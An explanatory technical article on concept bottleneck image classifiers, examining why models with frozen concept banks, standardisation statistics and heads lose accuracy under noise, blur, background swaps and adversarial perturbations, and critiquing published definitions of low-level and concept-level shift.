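# Why concept bottleneck models fail under distribution shift when their concepts are fixed

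## What a concept bottleneck model is and what is frozen at deployment

A concept bottleneck model classifies an input in two stages. It first scores the input on a list of concepts, which are properties with ordinary names, such as "striped" or "water". It then computes the class label from those scores alone. The scores act as a bottleneck because information they leave out cannot influence the label. Most work on these models concerns images.

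Researchers built concept bottleneck models for faces and for animals in 2009, but neural networks trained directly from pixels to labels soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the design with modern networks and gave it its present name. Today an engineer typically trains such a model once, freezes it and deploys it, and its accuracy can then fall when new inputs differ from the training data. Finding the cause of such a failure requires knowing the model's parts and which of them stayed fixed.

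### One image, from pixels to label

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) studies three concept bottleneck models as an operator would deploy them. One of its examples is a photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo. First, a pretrained network called the backbone turns the photograph into a list of numbers, its embedding. The backbone here is CLIP, an OpenAI network that places images and written descriptions in one shared space, so that a picture and a fitting phrase lie close together. The embedding has 512 numbers, none of which means anything to a reader.

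The concept layer comes next. It holds one detector per concept, usually a direction in the embedding space, and the detectors together form the concept bank. Each detector gives the image a concept score, usually the inner product of the embedding with the detector's direction, which grows as the two line up. The bank in this example has 2,048 concepts. This model rescales the scores to sum to one, so each is tiny, and the cockatoo's top concept gets only 0.00066. To make the scores comparable, the model standardises each one by subtracting the concept's average over clean training images and dividing by its standard deviation, here about 0.00003. The top concept's standardised score is +4.4, which means it is 4.4 standard deviations above its average. The last layer, the head, has a weight for each concept in each of 1,000 classes. It multiplies the standardised scores by these weights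 and adds up the products for each class. "Sulphur-crested cockatoo" has the largest total and becomes the label.

Without the rescaling and standardising, the whole model fits on one line, in the notation of Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*:

f(x) = W C φ(x) + b

Here x is the input, φ is the backbone, and φ(x) is the embedding, a vector of d numbers. The concept bank C is a matrix whose m rows are unit vectors, one per concept, so C φ(x) gives the m concept scores. The head's weight matrix W has one row for each of the L classes and one column per concept, and b adds a constant for each class. The output f(x) has one number per class, and the model predicts the class with the largest number.

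A small case shows the arithmetic. Let the embedding have three numbers, φ(x) = (1, 0.5, −0.25), and let the bank have two concepts: "yellow crest", with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and "long neck", with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The crest score is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 and the neck score is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Suppose the class "cockatoo" has weights 2 and −1 and constant 0, while "egret" has weights −1 and 2 and constant 0.5. Then:

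- cockatoo: 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.1 + 0 = 1.9
- egret: −1 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 = −0.3

The label is "cockatoo". The vector (0.64, −0.48, 0.36) is perpendicular to both concept directions, so adding any multiple of it to the embedding leaves both scores, and hence the label, unchanged. If that direction encoded beak shape, the bottleneck would prevent this model from using it.

### Readable reasons and corrected scores

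People accept this restriction because the sum also serves as an explanation. The cockatoo's score of 1.9 is made up of 2.0 from the crest and −0.1 from the neck. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) describes a skin-lesion model in which the concepts that raised the score for "malignant" included blue-whitish veils and irregular streaks, which dermatologists also treat as warning signs. A doctor can check such reasons against the picture.

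The other attraction is that a person can correct a score. Suppose someone sees no crest in the photograph from the small example and sets the crest score to 0. The totals become −0.1 for "cockatoo" and 0.7 for "egret", so the label changes to "egret" without retraining. Koh and colleagues tried this on knee x-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. They simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concept values with recorded ones. Two replacements per image cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

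In the same experiments, corrections made the grades slightly worse in a control model whose training had put too little weight on getting the concepts right, because the scores had drifted from the concepts they were named after. Corrections also helped less when the head was linear than when it was a small nonlinear network. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference, and most later models have linear heads. Correcting a score fixes only one prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed editing the head's weights instead, which changes every later prediction.

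### Where the concept bank comes from

In the original models, experts supplied the concepts and people labelled the training images with them. For a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the labels were noisy, they gave every bird of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote within that species. They then trained a network to predict the attributes and a head to predict the species from them. The two parts misclassified 19.9% of test birds when trained jointly and 24.3% when trained one after the other, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not increase error, and its main drawback overall was the labelling it required.

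Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc models avoid most of that labelling. They keep an existing backbone and learn each concept's direction from a separate collection of example images. For each concept, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of 50 images with the concept from those of 50 images without it, then used the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the detector. If the backbone is CLIP, the example images are unnecessary because CLIP's text encoder turns the word "stripes" into a vector that can serve as the direction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the backbone's own classifier reached 88.8%, while the post-hoc models reached 77.7% with directions learned from images and 83.3% with directions from text.

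A language model can also supply the concept names. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3 for each class's most important features, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed names longer than 30 characters, names too similar to a class name or to one another, and names that matched hardly any training images according to CLIP. For each remaining name, they trained a direction so that its scores across images tracked CLIP's scores for how well each image matched the name, and they dropped concepts where the two still agreed poorly. The head keeps only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, few enough for a person to read. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the resulting model reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network.

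Two further methods find the concept directions first and name them afterwards. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for explaining existing networks. It adjusts a set of directions until the scores alone are enough to recover the network's predictions, with an added term that keeps the directions distinct and ties each one to a group of similar image patches. A person still has to look at the patches to name each direction. In *DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024), a segmentation model cuts objects and parts out of about 50 training images per class, the backbone embeds the crops, and a clustering algorithm groups them. The centre of each cluster becomes a concept direction, and CLIP names it with the nearest common English word. A user can also type a word, such as "stone", and delete every concept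 that resembles it.

Several of these designs are still in daily use, though all except DCBM, which was presented at a conference in 2025, are now old. Zhang and colleagues tested the post-hoc, label-free and DCBM designs in 2026, and their post-hoc model for birds still uses the 112 attributes from 2020. The GPT-3 recipe is still used with newer language models. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) follows its three kinds of prompt, and *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) gives two of them to GPT-4. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives cost as the main reason for using language models to define concepts, but warns that such concepts add an unknown amount of labelling noise. Later work also uses directions without names. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) derives its concept bank from the backbone's embeddings, and a multimodal language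 model then describes each concept. Some researchers still defend expert lists where experts already have a vocabulary. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the example of a haematologist who specifies the features of blood cells.

### Source, target and the models used for comparison

The source is the model's training data, and the target is the data it receives after deployment. Unlike source images, target images usually have no labels, so the operator may have no direct sign that accuracy has dropped.

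A low score on the target data can come from either the backbone or the concept layer, so researchers run two other classifiers on the same backbone for comparison. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained directly on the source embeddings, without concepts. A zero-shot classifier is not trained on the task. It embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each class and picks the class whose phrase embedding is closest to the image's. If all three models fail, researchers suspect the backbone. If only the probe and the bottleneck model fail, the cause is more likely something they learned from the source data.

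On clean images, Zhang and colleagues measured the following accuracies, all with the same CLIP backbone:

| Model | Concepts, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet | Concepts, birds | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 2,048 | 69.8% | 1,024 | 75.8% |
| Label-free | 4,589 | 75.5% | 329 | 75.1% |
| Post-hoc | 4,589 | 72.0% | 112 | 77.7% |
| Zero-shot | none | 68.3% | none | 55.4% |
| Linear probe | none | 79.7% | none | 81.4% |

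The probe outperforms the bottleneck on both datasets, and the formula gives a reason to expect this. W and C multiply into a single matrix, so a bottleneck with a linear head is a linear classifier on embeddings with an added constraint. A probe can use the same combined weights or better ones. In the small example, the cockatoo's combined weights are (1.2, 1.0, −0.8), and applying them directly to the embedding again gives 1.9.

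Published comparisons do not always fit this logic. On CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, Choi and colleagues report 66.7% for their linear probe and 83.9% for a bottleneck with directions learned by Yeh and colleagues' method. A constraint can sometimes help a classifier generalise, but it is unlikely to explain a 17-point gap. The gap more probably comes from how they trained the two models, or from a step in the bottleneck that the one-line formula omits. A bottleneck that beats its probe is therefore weak evidence that concepts help.

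### Four things that "fixed" can mean

Papers often describe a deployed model's concepts as fixed. The word can apply to four separate parts:

1. The list of names, which settles what the model has a detector for. If nobody put "beak" on the list, C has no row for it. Adding it later takes a new row in C and a new column in W.
2. The detector directions, which are the numbers inside those rows. The names never enter the arithmetic, so a direction can move while its name stays the same, and a direction can be wrong for its name from the start.
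3. The statistics for standardising, an average and a spread for each concept, estimated on source images. With a spread of 0.00003, as in the cockatoo's top concept, a drift of 0.00003 in the raw score counts as a full standard deviation.
4. The head's weights, W and b, which encode how much each concept counted for each class in the source data.

Zhang and colleagues freeze all four, as well as the backbone. Choi and colleagues observe that the bank, by which they mean the names and the directions, stays static after deployment in all earlier work they know of. When the parts are frozen also depends on the model. A post-hoc model's bank is frozen before the head is trained, whereas the joint version of the 2020 models trains the detectors and head together and freezes both at the end.

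The four parts differ in what it takes to change them. Updating the averages and spreads requires only unlabelled target images, while updating the weights requires labels or guesses at labels. Adding a name requires a person or program to detect that a concept is missing.

They also differ in how tightly they constrain the model, which depends a good deal on the size of the bank. Retraining the head on a fixed bank can produce only linear classifiers whose weights are combinations of the bank's directions. The small case has two directions in a three-dimensional space, so retraining can never reach one of the dimensions. Choi and colleagues describe banks as much smaller than the embedding, as do Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. That is true of the 112 bird attributes but not of the text-based ImageNet banks in the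 table, which have 4,589 directions in a 512-dimensional space. If 512 of those directions are linearly independent, a head can reproduce any linear probe exactly. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a related result for randomly drawn directions that have no meaning. When the embeddings occupy a flat subspace with no more dimensions than the bank has directions, a suitable head fully recovers the original classifier's output.

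When the concept bank is large, freezing the concept directions restricts very little of what a linear head can compute. The head's frozen weights are a tighter limit, as is the penalty that keeps most of those weights at zero to make the model easier to read. With a bank of about a hundred concepts, the fixed list of concepts may be the tightest limit.

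## Two kinds of shift and what each asks of a frozen model

Many researchers have expected the bottleneck itself to make a model robust, in which case freezing the model would do little harm. *CONDA* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of their 2024 paper, describes this expectation as a central premise of concept bottleneck models. The idea is that unimportant changes to the input should matter less once an embedding has passed through the concepts.

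Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) formalize the idea in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*. They measure a classifier's vulnerability by the size of its gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the pixels change. A bottleneck model computes h(g(x)), where g turns pixels into concept scores and h turns those scores into labels. By the chain rule, its gradient is the product of the gradients of g and h. They argue that this product must be smaller than the gradient of an ordinary network because g discards irrelevant variation.

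The chain rule does not deliver that conclusion. Shrink every concept score tenfold and multiply every weight by ten, and g looks ten times steadier while the classifier is exactly the same. An ordinary network also has the form h(g(x)), as Rasheed and colleagues note when they build one for comparison. They add that concept scores cannot carry more information about the label than the image does. This is true, but it shows only that a bottleneck can lose information, and the lost part might be useful. That g discards the right things is an assumption, and it breaks down into four premises:

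1. The concept scores ignore pixel changes that do not alter the concepts. Grain in a photograph of a duck should leave the score for "webbed feet" where it was.
2. The head's weights stay right when the mix of concepts changes. If ducks start to appear on lawns, weights learned from ducks on ponds must still lead to "duck".
3. The bank holds every concept the task needs. A head cannot use webbed feet if no detector scores them.
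4. Each detector measures what its name says. If the "webbed feet" detector really responds to water, its score will drop on the lawn even though the feet are still there.

If all four premises hold, the frozen model classifies the duck correctly in both places. One false premise is enough to make it fail, and the remedy depends on which premise is false. Unsteady or misnamed detectors are a fault in the bank's directions, outdated weights are a fault in the head, and a missing concept is a fault in the list of names.

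### Choi and colleagues' definitions

To say which premise a given change puts at risk, Choi and colleagues define two kinds of shift. They start from a set of input transformations, such as adding noise or replacing a background. Source images arrive untransformed, while at least some target images have gone through a transformation, and each keeps its label. For either dataset, P_con is the distribution of concept scores, which records how often each combination of scores occurs. P_pred is the distribution of the head's outputs. The definitions compare source (s) and target (t):

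- Low-level shift: P_con(t) = P_con(s)
- Concept-level shift: P_con(t) ≠ P_con(s), but P_pred(t) = P_pred(s)

Their examples of low-level shift are noise, blur and pixelation. The head receives the same distribution of scores as before, so P_pred stays the same. Their example of concept-level shift is a land background in place of a water background. The scores for land and water should change, but a good classifier should still predict the same birds.

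A deployed model can then fail in three ways:

1. *Non-robust concept bottleneck under low-level shift.* Noise changes P_con, which should have stayed the same, and the head works from distorted scores.
2. *Non-robust classifier under concept-level shift.* P_con changes, as it should, but the frozen head lets P_pred change as well.
3. *Incomplete concept set.* No head working from this bank could keep P_pred the same, so new weights would not help.

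These match the premises that the concept scores stay steady, the weights remain valid and the concept bank is sufficient. They include no separate category for a detector that measures something other than the concept it is named after.

### A shift that the definitions miss

An example is a task with two equally common classes, landbirds and waterbirds. In the source data, every bird appears against its usual background, and in the target data the backgrounds are swapped. The bank has only two concepts, "land" and "water", and the head has learned to predict "landbird" when the "land" concept is active.

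| Image | Share of source | Share of target | Scores (land, water) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 50% | 0% | (1, 0) | landbird |
| Waterbird on water | 50% | 0% | (0, 1) | waterbird |
| Landbird on water | 0% | 50% | (0, 1) | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | 0% | 50% | (1, 0) | landbird |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, although half the images score (1, 0) and half score (0, 1) both before and after the shift. P_con has not changed, so this is by definition a low-level shift, in the same category as blur. P_pred has not changed either, and none of the three failure modes applies.

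Choi and colleagues ran an experiment close to this example. In the version of the Waterbirds dataset they used, the target completely reverses the source backgrounds. One of their concept banks had nature, colour and texture concepts but none for parts of a bird, and the average accuracy of the frozen model using that bank fell from 97.8% to 32.0%.

Both distributions pool all the classes, so they show how often each score and each answer occurs, but not whether the answers go to the right images. Taken literally, the equations allow a head that gives every image the same output. That head's P_pred never changes, so some head always satisfies the condition and no bank counts as incomplete.

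P_con also depends on the detectors. Suppose an engineer adds the same noise to the same photographs and runs them through two banks. If only the second bank's scores change, the noise is a low-level shift for the first model but not for the second, where it is a concept-level shift only if P_pred stays the same. If the equations are definitions, the first failure mode is impossible, because a shift that alters P_con is not low-level. Choi and colleagues evidently mean the equations as requirements that a good model would meet, since they describe the failures as violations of them. That is sensible, but it leaves open what makes noise low-level.

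### Defining shift by what is in the picture

Both defects disappear if the definitions refer to the concepts truly present instead of the scores, and if they compare one class at a time. Let a(x) be the list of concepts that a careful observer would find in image x, and let y be the class:

- Low-level shift: the pixels differ, but P(a | y) is the same in source and target for every class.
- Concept-level shift: P(a | y) differs between source and target for at least one class.

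In the swapped-background example, the share of landbirds pictured on land falls from 100% to 0%, so the shift is concept-level regardless of the detectors' output. When the target consists of altered copies of source images, as with artificial noise, a stricter test can require a(x) to be the same for each image before and after. This testing requires someone to annotate target images or know exactly how they were altered. Choi and colleagues' method for updating a deployed model already compares score distributions class by class, but it has to rely on detector scores and guessed labels.

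Low-level and concept-level shifts place different demands on a frozen model, which can meet one and fail the other. Under a low-level shift, the correct concept scores stay the same, so the detectors only need to keep producing them. Under a concept-level shift, the correct scores change. When the duck walks onto the lawn, the score for water should fall and the score for grass should rise. The head must then predict "waterbird" from a combination of scores that may never have appeared in training.

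### Fog, a hidden beak and a different stain

Some shifts are low-level under one concept vocabulary and concept-level under another. Choi and colleagues test low-level shift on CIFAR images with fifteen artificial corruptions, including fog. Treating fog as low-level makes sense when the task is telling cats from trucks, because fog is then a nuisance like blur. But a model that rates driving conditions must detect "foggy" as a concept, so the same overlay is a concept-level shift. Thick fog can also hide parts of the image, so light and heavy fog may belong in different categories even for cats and trucks. Real fog brings further changes that an overlay lacks, such as headlights and empty pavements.

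When a grey square covers a bird's beak, it seems better to count only the features still visible, because a detector has no other information. The square then causes a concept-level shift, so the beak score should fall and the head should recognise the bird from its other features. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) also lists robustness to masked images separately from robustness to small perturbations. In the 2020 bird models, however, every bird of a species shares one list of attributes, so the recorded label for beak shape stays the same under the square, and a drop in the beak score counts as a mistake.

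The hardest case is Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five medical centres that stain and photograph tissue differently. The task is to detect cancer. Choi and colleagues train on three hospitals and test on another. They classify this as a "natural shift", but remark that it resembles a low-level shift. A pathologist who looks at the size and arrangement of cells would agree, since a paler stain leaves both unchanged. But one of the concept banks they used on these slides consists of colour and texture concepts. For that bank, a stain that turns purple tissue pink changes which concepts are truly present, so the output of an accurate "purple" detector should change too.

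The vocabulary used to classify a shift should therefore come from the task, not from the concept bank being tested. Otherwise, a poorly chosen bank changes the classification of the shift that reveals its weakness. In a pathologist's vocabulary, a change in stain is a low-level shift, and a bank of colours is a poor choice of concepts for handling it.

### Covariate shift, label shift and "concept shift"

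Statisticians have an older set of terms, which describe inputs and labels without mentioning named concepts:

| Term | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of input occurs, P(x) | The label for a given input, P(y \| x) | More photographs taken at dusk |
| Label shift | How common each class is, P(y) | The inputs within each class, P(x \| y) | Migration brings more waterbirds |
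| Concept shift | The label for a given input, P(y \| x) | Often the inputs themselves | Doctors adopt a stricter arthritis scale, so the same x-ray moves up a grade |

In "concept shift", the word "concept" means the relation between inputs and labels that a classifier is supposed to learn. The term is easily confused with concept-level shift, which usually leaves that relation unchanged. For example, a duck photographed on a lawn is still labeled a waterbird. Swapped backgrounds and noise are normally covariate shifts.

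The head, however, receives only a list of scores. In the swapped-background example, a high land score always goes with "landbird" in the source and "waterbird" in the target. The covariate shift in the photographs becomes a concept shift in the scores because the bank leaves out everything about the birds that stayed the same. With stable scores for bill and feet, the head could have learned a relation that holds in both domains. New weights can fit the reversed relation, but no single set of weights on the two background scores can be right in both the source and the target.

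Label shift is another reason to make the comparison class by class. If waterbirds rise from half of the images to nine tenths, both P_con and P_pred change, and the shift fits neither of Choi and colleagues' categories. Label shift cannot occur in their set-up, because every transformed image keeps its label and the class proportions stay the same. Under the class-by-class definitions, a pure label shift is neither low-level nor concept-level. Real deployments can combine all of these shifts. For example, a new hospital may use a different stain, treat sicker patients and have a different grading habit.

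### Do bottlenecks help under attack?

Researchers still disagree about whether bottlenecks make models more robust to adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for the tiny pixel changes that do the most damage. Such an attack is a low-level shift chosen by an opponent, so it is a worst case for the premise that concept scores ignore irrelevant pixels.

Rasheed and colleagues found that bottlenecks can withstand adversarial attacks better than an ordinary network. They trained the same architecture in three ways: as an ordinary network, as a bottleneck with both parts trained jointly, and as a bottleneck with the parts trained one after the other (sequentially). They then attacked the label prediction with projected gradient descent, which alters the image in repeated small steps that raise the error, with a cap on the change to each pixel. On CUB, the dataset of 200 bird species that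 Koh and colleagues used, the ordinary network was ahead on clean images and under the weakest attacks. At a cap of 0.005, the sequential bottleneck led it by 10.7 percentage points and the joint bottleneck by 9.0. On handwritten digits, the sequential bottleneck led the ordinary network by 3.7 points, but one of the "concepts" was the digit itself, so the bottleneck hardly restricted the model.

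The benefit disappeared when Rasheed and colleagues used a standard defence, adding attacked images to the training data. The ordinary network then beat the bottlenecks on CUB by about 9%. It also did better on CUB against two other attack methods, which they tried only on the defended models. The evidence in favour of undefended bottlenecks therefore comes from a single attack method, and the results do not fully support the researchers' conclusion that bottlenecks are inherently more robust.

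Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, altered images to change the predicted concepts while keeping the label the same. In one example, an altered knee x-ray gets a very high score for bone spurs but keeps its arthritis grade, which could prompt treatment for a problem that does not exist. On CUB, attempts to erase a concept succeeded 66% of the time against joint models and 56% against sequential ones. An ordinary attack aimed at the label erased only 1%. Another attack, which both erased and added concepts, left an overlap of about 0.2 between the old and new concept lists, where 1 would mean identical lists. Training on perturbed images cut successful erasures on CUB to 23% in the best case.

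These results show that a bottleneck's explanation can be wrong while its answer is right. They do not show that a bottleneck mislabels more images than an ordinary network, because the attack has to leave the label unchanged and an ordinary network has no named concepts to erase. Both studies found that sequential training was more robust than joint training.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile*, trace the conflict to these differences in what researchers perturb and measure. To compare models on equal terms, they built their test around an image generator. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture, and one of its middle layers represents named concepts as on or off. They can add noise to the latent code (a geometric perturbation) or switch chosen concepts (a semantic perturbation). An ordinary ResNet-50 classifier and a post-hoc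 bottleneck on the same backbone then each label the picture. The test uses only generated images that both models label the same way before the perturbation, and counts how often each model's label changes.

For CUB, with 15 concepts in the generator, they averaged over five random subsets of 200 images:

| Perturbation | Labels flipped, ordinary | Labels flipped, bottleneck | Corrected p-value |
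|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 0.086 |
| Latent noise 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise 0.5 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.098 |
| 1 concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| 2 concepts switched | 58.4% | 60.9% | 0.073 |
| 5 concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |
| 10 concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.098 |

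The bottleneck does slightly worse in every row, but only the difference at five switched concepts remains significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction for the nine comparisons. Each difference passes the usual 0.05 threshold on its own, but making nine comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. Even the remaining difference may be less significant than it appears, because the five subsets can share images and so are not fully independent.

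RIVAL-10, a collection of about 26,000 images in ten everyday classes with 18 annotated attributes, was too easy to show a difference between the models. Latent noise flipped almost no labels, and switching ten concepts flipped about 6% for both models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues made the task harder by adding ten classes that resemble the original ones. The bottleneck was now steadier, with 6.1% of its labels flipped at noise 0.3, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary classifier. They conclude that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar. But when they used DenseNet-161 as the backbone, with the same twenty classes and noise level, the bottleneck flipped 10.0% of labels and the ordinary classifier 6.7%. This result, reported in their appendix, weakens their conclusion.

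Deliberate attacks through the generator gave a clearer pattern, in which the bottleneck was more accurate than the ordinary classifier under attacks on the latent code but less accurate under attacks on the concepts. On CUB, at the stronger of two settings, the latent attack left the ordinary classifier with 8% accuracy and the bottleneck with 23.5%, while the concept attack left them with 44% and 41%. At the weaker setting, the ordinary classifier's lead under the concept attack was wider, at 72% to 60.5%. A third measure, randomised smoothing, takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input and derives a distance within which the vote provably cannot change. For latent noise on CUB, that distance was generally larger for the ordinary classifier. Which model is more robust therefore depends on the measure, even when the perturbation space is the same.

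This supports Zhang, Hu and colleagues' explanation, although the designs of the two earlier studies are nearly enough to settle the matter. A model's label predictions can hold up under one attack while its concept predictions fail under another. The new experiments use post-hoc models with frozen backbones and do not attack pixels directly, so they do not repeat either study.

They also count every flipped label as a failure, which is doubtful for switched concepts. A bird with ten of its fifteen attributes reversed may no longer belong to the same species, in which case a good classifier should change its answer. Latent noise has a similar problem, because at strength 0.3 it changed about two of the fifteen concepts on average. It is therefore not a low-level shift, and the flip rates cannot show whether concept scores ignore irrelevant pixels. Ordinary noise and blur give a cleaner test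 because they leave the bird unchanged.

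## Changes in pixels: how noise and blur reach the concept scores

Noise and blur don't change the subject of a photograph, so an ideal model would give the clean and corrupted versions the same concept scores. In a frozen model, the corruption affects the scores only by changing the embedding. If the embedding moves from z to z + δ, the score of a concept detector with direction c changes by the inner product c · δ. If the model standardises its scores, it also divides this change by σ, the spread of that concept's scores over clean training images. Each class total changes by the sum of these score changes, each multiplied by the class's weight for that concept.

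In the cockatoo example from the first section, the clean embedding (1, 0.5, −0.25) gave a crest score of 1.0 and a neck score of 0.1. Suppose noise adds δ = (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The crest score falls by 0.7 to 0.3 and the neck score rises by 0.1 to 0.2. The totals become 0.4 for "cockatoo" and 0.6 for "egret", so the label flips. The harm depends on the direction of the movement as well as its size, since adding (0.64, −0.48, 0.36) instead, which has almost the same length, would change neither score.

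### A cockatoo that becomes an egret

The same mistake occurs in a real model. Zhang and colleagues took the cockatoo photograph that DCBM classifies correctly and blacked out about 7% of its pixels at random, as dead pixels in a camera sensor would. The top concept's score fell 12%, from 0.00066 to 0.00058. Because the concept's spread on clean images is only 0.00003, its standardised score fell from +4.4 to +1.6, and its contribution to "sulphur-crested cockatoo" shrank by almost two thirds. Other concept scores also changed, and the model predicted "American egret". Salt-and-pepper noise of the same severity, which leaves the bird easy to recognise, also led to an egret prediction.

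Because DCBM's 2,048 scores sum to one, the average concept gets about 0.00049, and even the cockatoo's top concept was only a third above that. Dividing by such a small spread enlarges the drop, which Zhang and colleagues describe as amplifying the damage, but it enlarges the useful differences between birds by the same factor. Skipping the division and scaling up the head's weights to compensate would leave every label the same. The size of the corruption's effect matters relative to the concept's normal spread, and in this example the drop was nearly three times that spread.

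The near-equal scores make the model harder to monitor. Their sum never changes. Even at the highest severity, their overall size (the square root of the sum of squares) changed by less than 0.1%, and their entropy, which measures how evenly the total is divided, changed by less than 0.001. An alarm on any of these three quantities would not go off even when the order of the concepts changed almost completely, because swapping scores among concepts leaves all three the same.

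Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring ranks instead. They measured the change in ranks by comparing each corrupted image with its clean copy, but an operator does not have clean copies. An operator could instead average each concept's standardised score over many recent images. The average should stay near zero if the images resemble the training data, though it would also drift if the camera started to photograph different birds.

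### Ten corruptions and three models

The full study passed each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 5,794 CUB test images through the same frozen pipeline twice, once clean and once corrupted. Four of the ten corruptions came from a standard benchmark: Gaussian noise, motion blur, JPEG compression and fog. Zhang and colleagues built the other six to imitate failing sensors and dirty lenses: random dead pixels, salt-and-pepper noise, lost rows and columns, a regular grid of lost pixels, scattered droplets and a large covered patch. Each corruption has five severity levels. The benchmark corruptions kept their published levels. For the other six, the researchers set the levels by measuring how much the images changed, before they ran any model on them. The covered patch, for example, grows from 2% of the image to 30%.

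At severity 5, the averages over the ten corruptions were:

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Top concept changed | Overlap of top five | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 70% | 27% | 91% | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Label-free, ImageNet | 75% | 35% | 83% | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Post-hoc, ImageNet | 72% | 32% | 82% | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| DCBM, CUB | 76% | 16% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.20 |
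| Label-free, CUB | 75% | 23% | 94% | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Post-hoc, CUB | 78% | 29% | 89% | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The overlap is the number of concepts in both top-five lists divided by the number in at least one, so one shared concept gives 0.11. The rank correlation compares the order of all the concepts and is 1 if the order stays the same.

Gaussian noise lowered accuracy the most in every case, leaving 5% to 9% on ImageNet and 3% to 8% on CUB. The covered patch was the mildest corruption on ImageNet, where accuracy stayed between 47% and 54%. A patch or thick fog can hide a beak, so both are partly concept-level shifts under the class-by-class definitions. But these ambiguous cases do not account for the losses, since motion blur hides no particular part of the bird and still cut ImageNet accuracy to between 14% and 20%.

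Corruption too mild to change a model's label can still change its explanation. Zhang and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10, where the lightest grid of dead pixels changed DCBM's top concept in 85% of images but lowered accuracy only from 95% to 92%. Motion blur reordered the cockatoo's concepts about as much as the dead pixels had, but the new scores still produced the label "cockatoo".

Some of these changes may mean little to a reader. If "crest of yellow feathers" replaces "yellow crest" as the top concept, that counts as a change just as it would for two unrelated concepts, and a bank of 4,589 phrases probably contains many such pairs. But near-synonyms are unlikely to be the main cause, because the post-hoc model for birds has only 112 attributes and its top concept still changed in 89% of images.

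### How far is 44 degrees?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that corruption leaves the direction of the embedding "largely preserved" and that the main change appears in the concept scores. Their evidence is the cosine between clean and corrupted embeddings, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. On ImageNet at severity 5, the cosine averaged 0.72, an angle of about 44 degrees, and even with Gaussian noise it was 0.59. Whether 44 degrees is small depends on the usual angle between embeddings of photographs of different things.

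That angle is well below 90 degrees, because CLIP's image embeddings all lie in one narrow cone. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared all pairs among 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes and found an average cosine of 0.47 for CLIP's vision transformer. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) found that the length of the average image embedding is 0.94 times the typical spread around it. If two images share that average and otherwise vary independently, their expected cosine is about 0.94² / (0.94² + 1), which is also 0.47. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) gives a lower average, around 0.3.

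A cosine similarity of 0.47 means that the embeddings of two unrelated photographs are about 62 degrees apart. Severe corruption moves an image's embedding 44 degrees from that of its clean version on average, and severe Gaussian noise moves it 54 degrees. These shifts are close enough to the angle between unrelated photographs that the embedding is hard to describe as largely preserved.

The two stages also use different scales. Standardising subtracts each concept's average, so the standardised scores of two unrelated images should have a correlation near zero, while their embeddings have a cosine of 0.47. To put the embedding on a similar scale, let b be the cosine of unrelated images and s the cosine of a clean and a corrupted copy. Then (s − b) / (1 − b) is 1 for identical embeddings and 0 for unrelated ones. Taking b = 0.47 and the ImageNet figures at severity 5 gives:

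| Corruption | Cosine s | Rescaled | Rank correlation: DCBM | Label-free | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Motion blur | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
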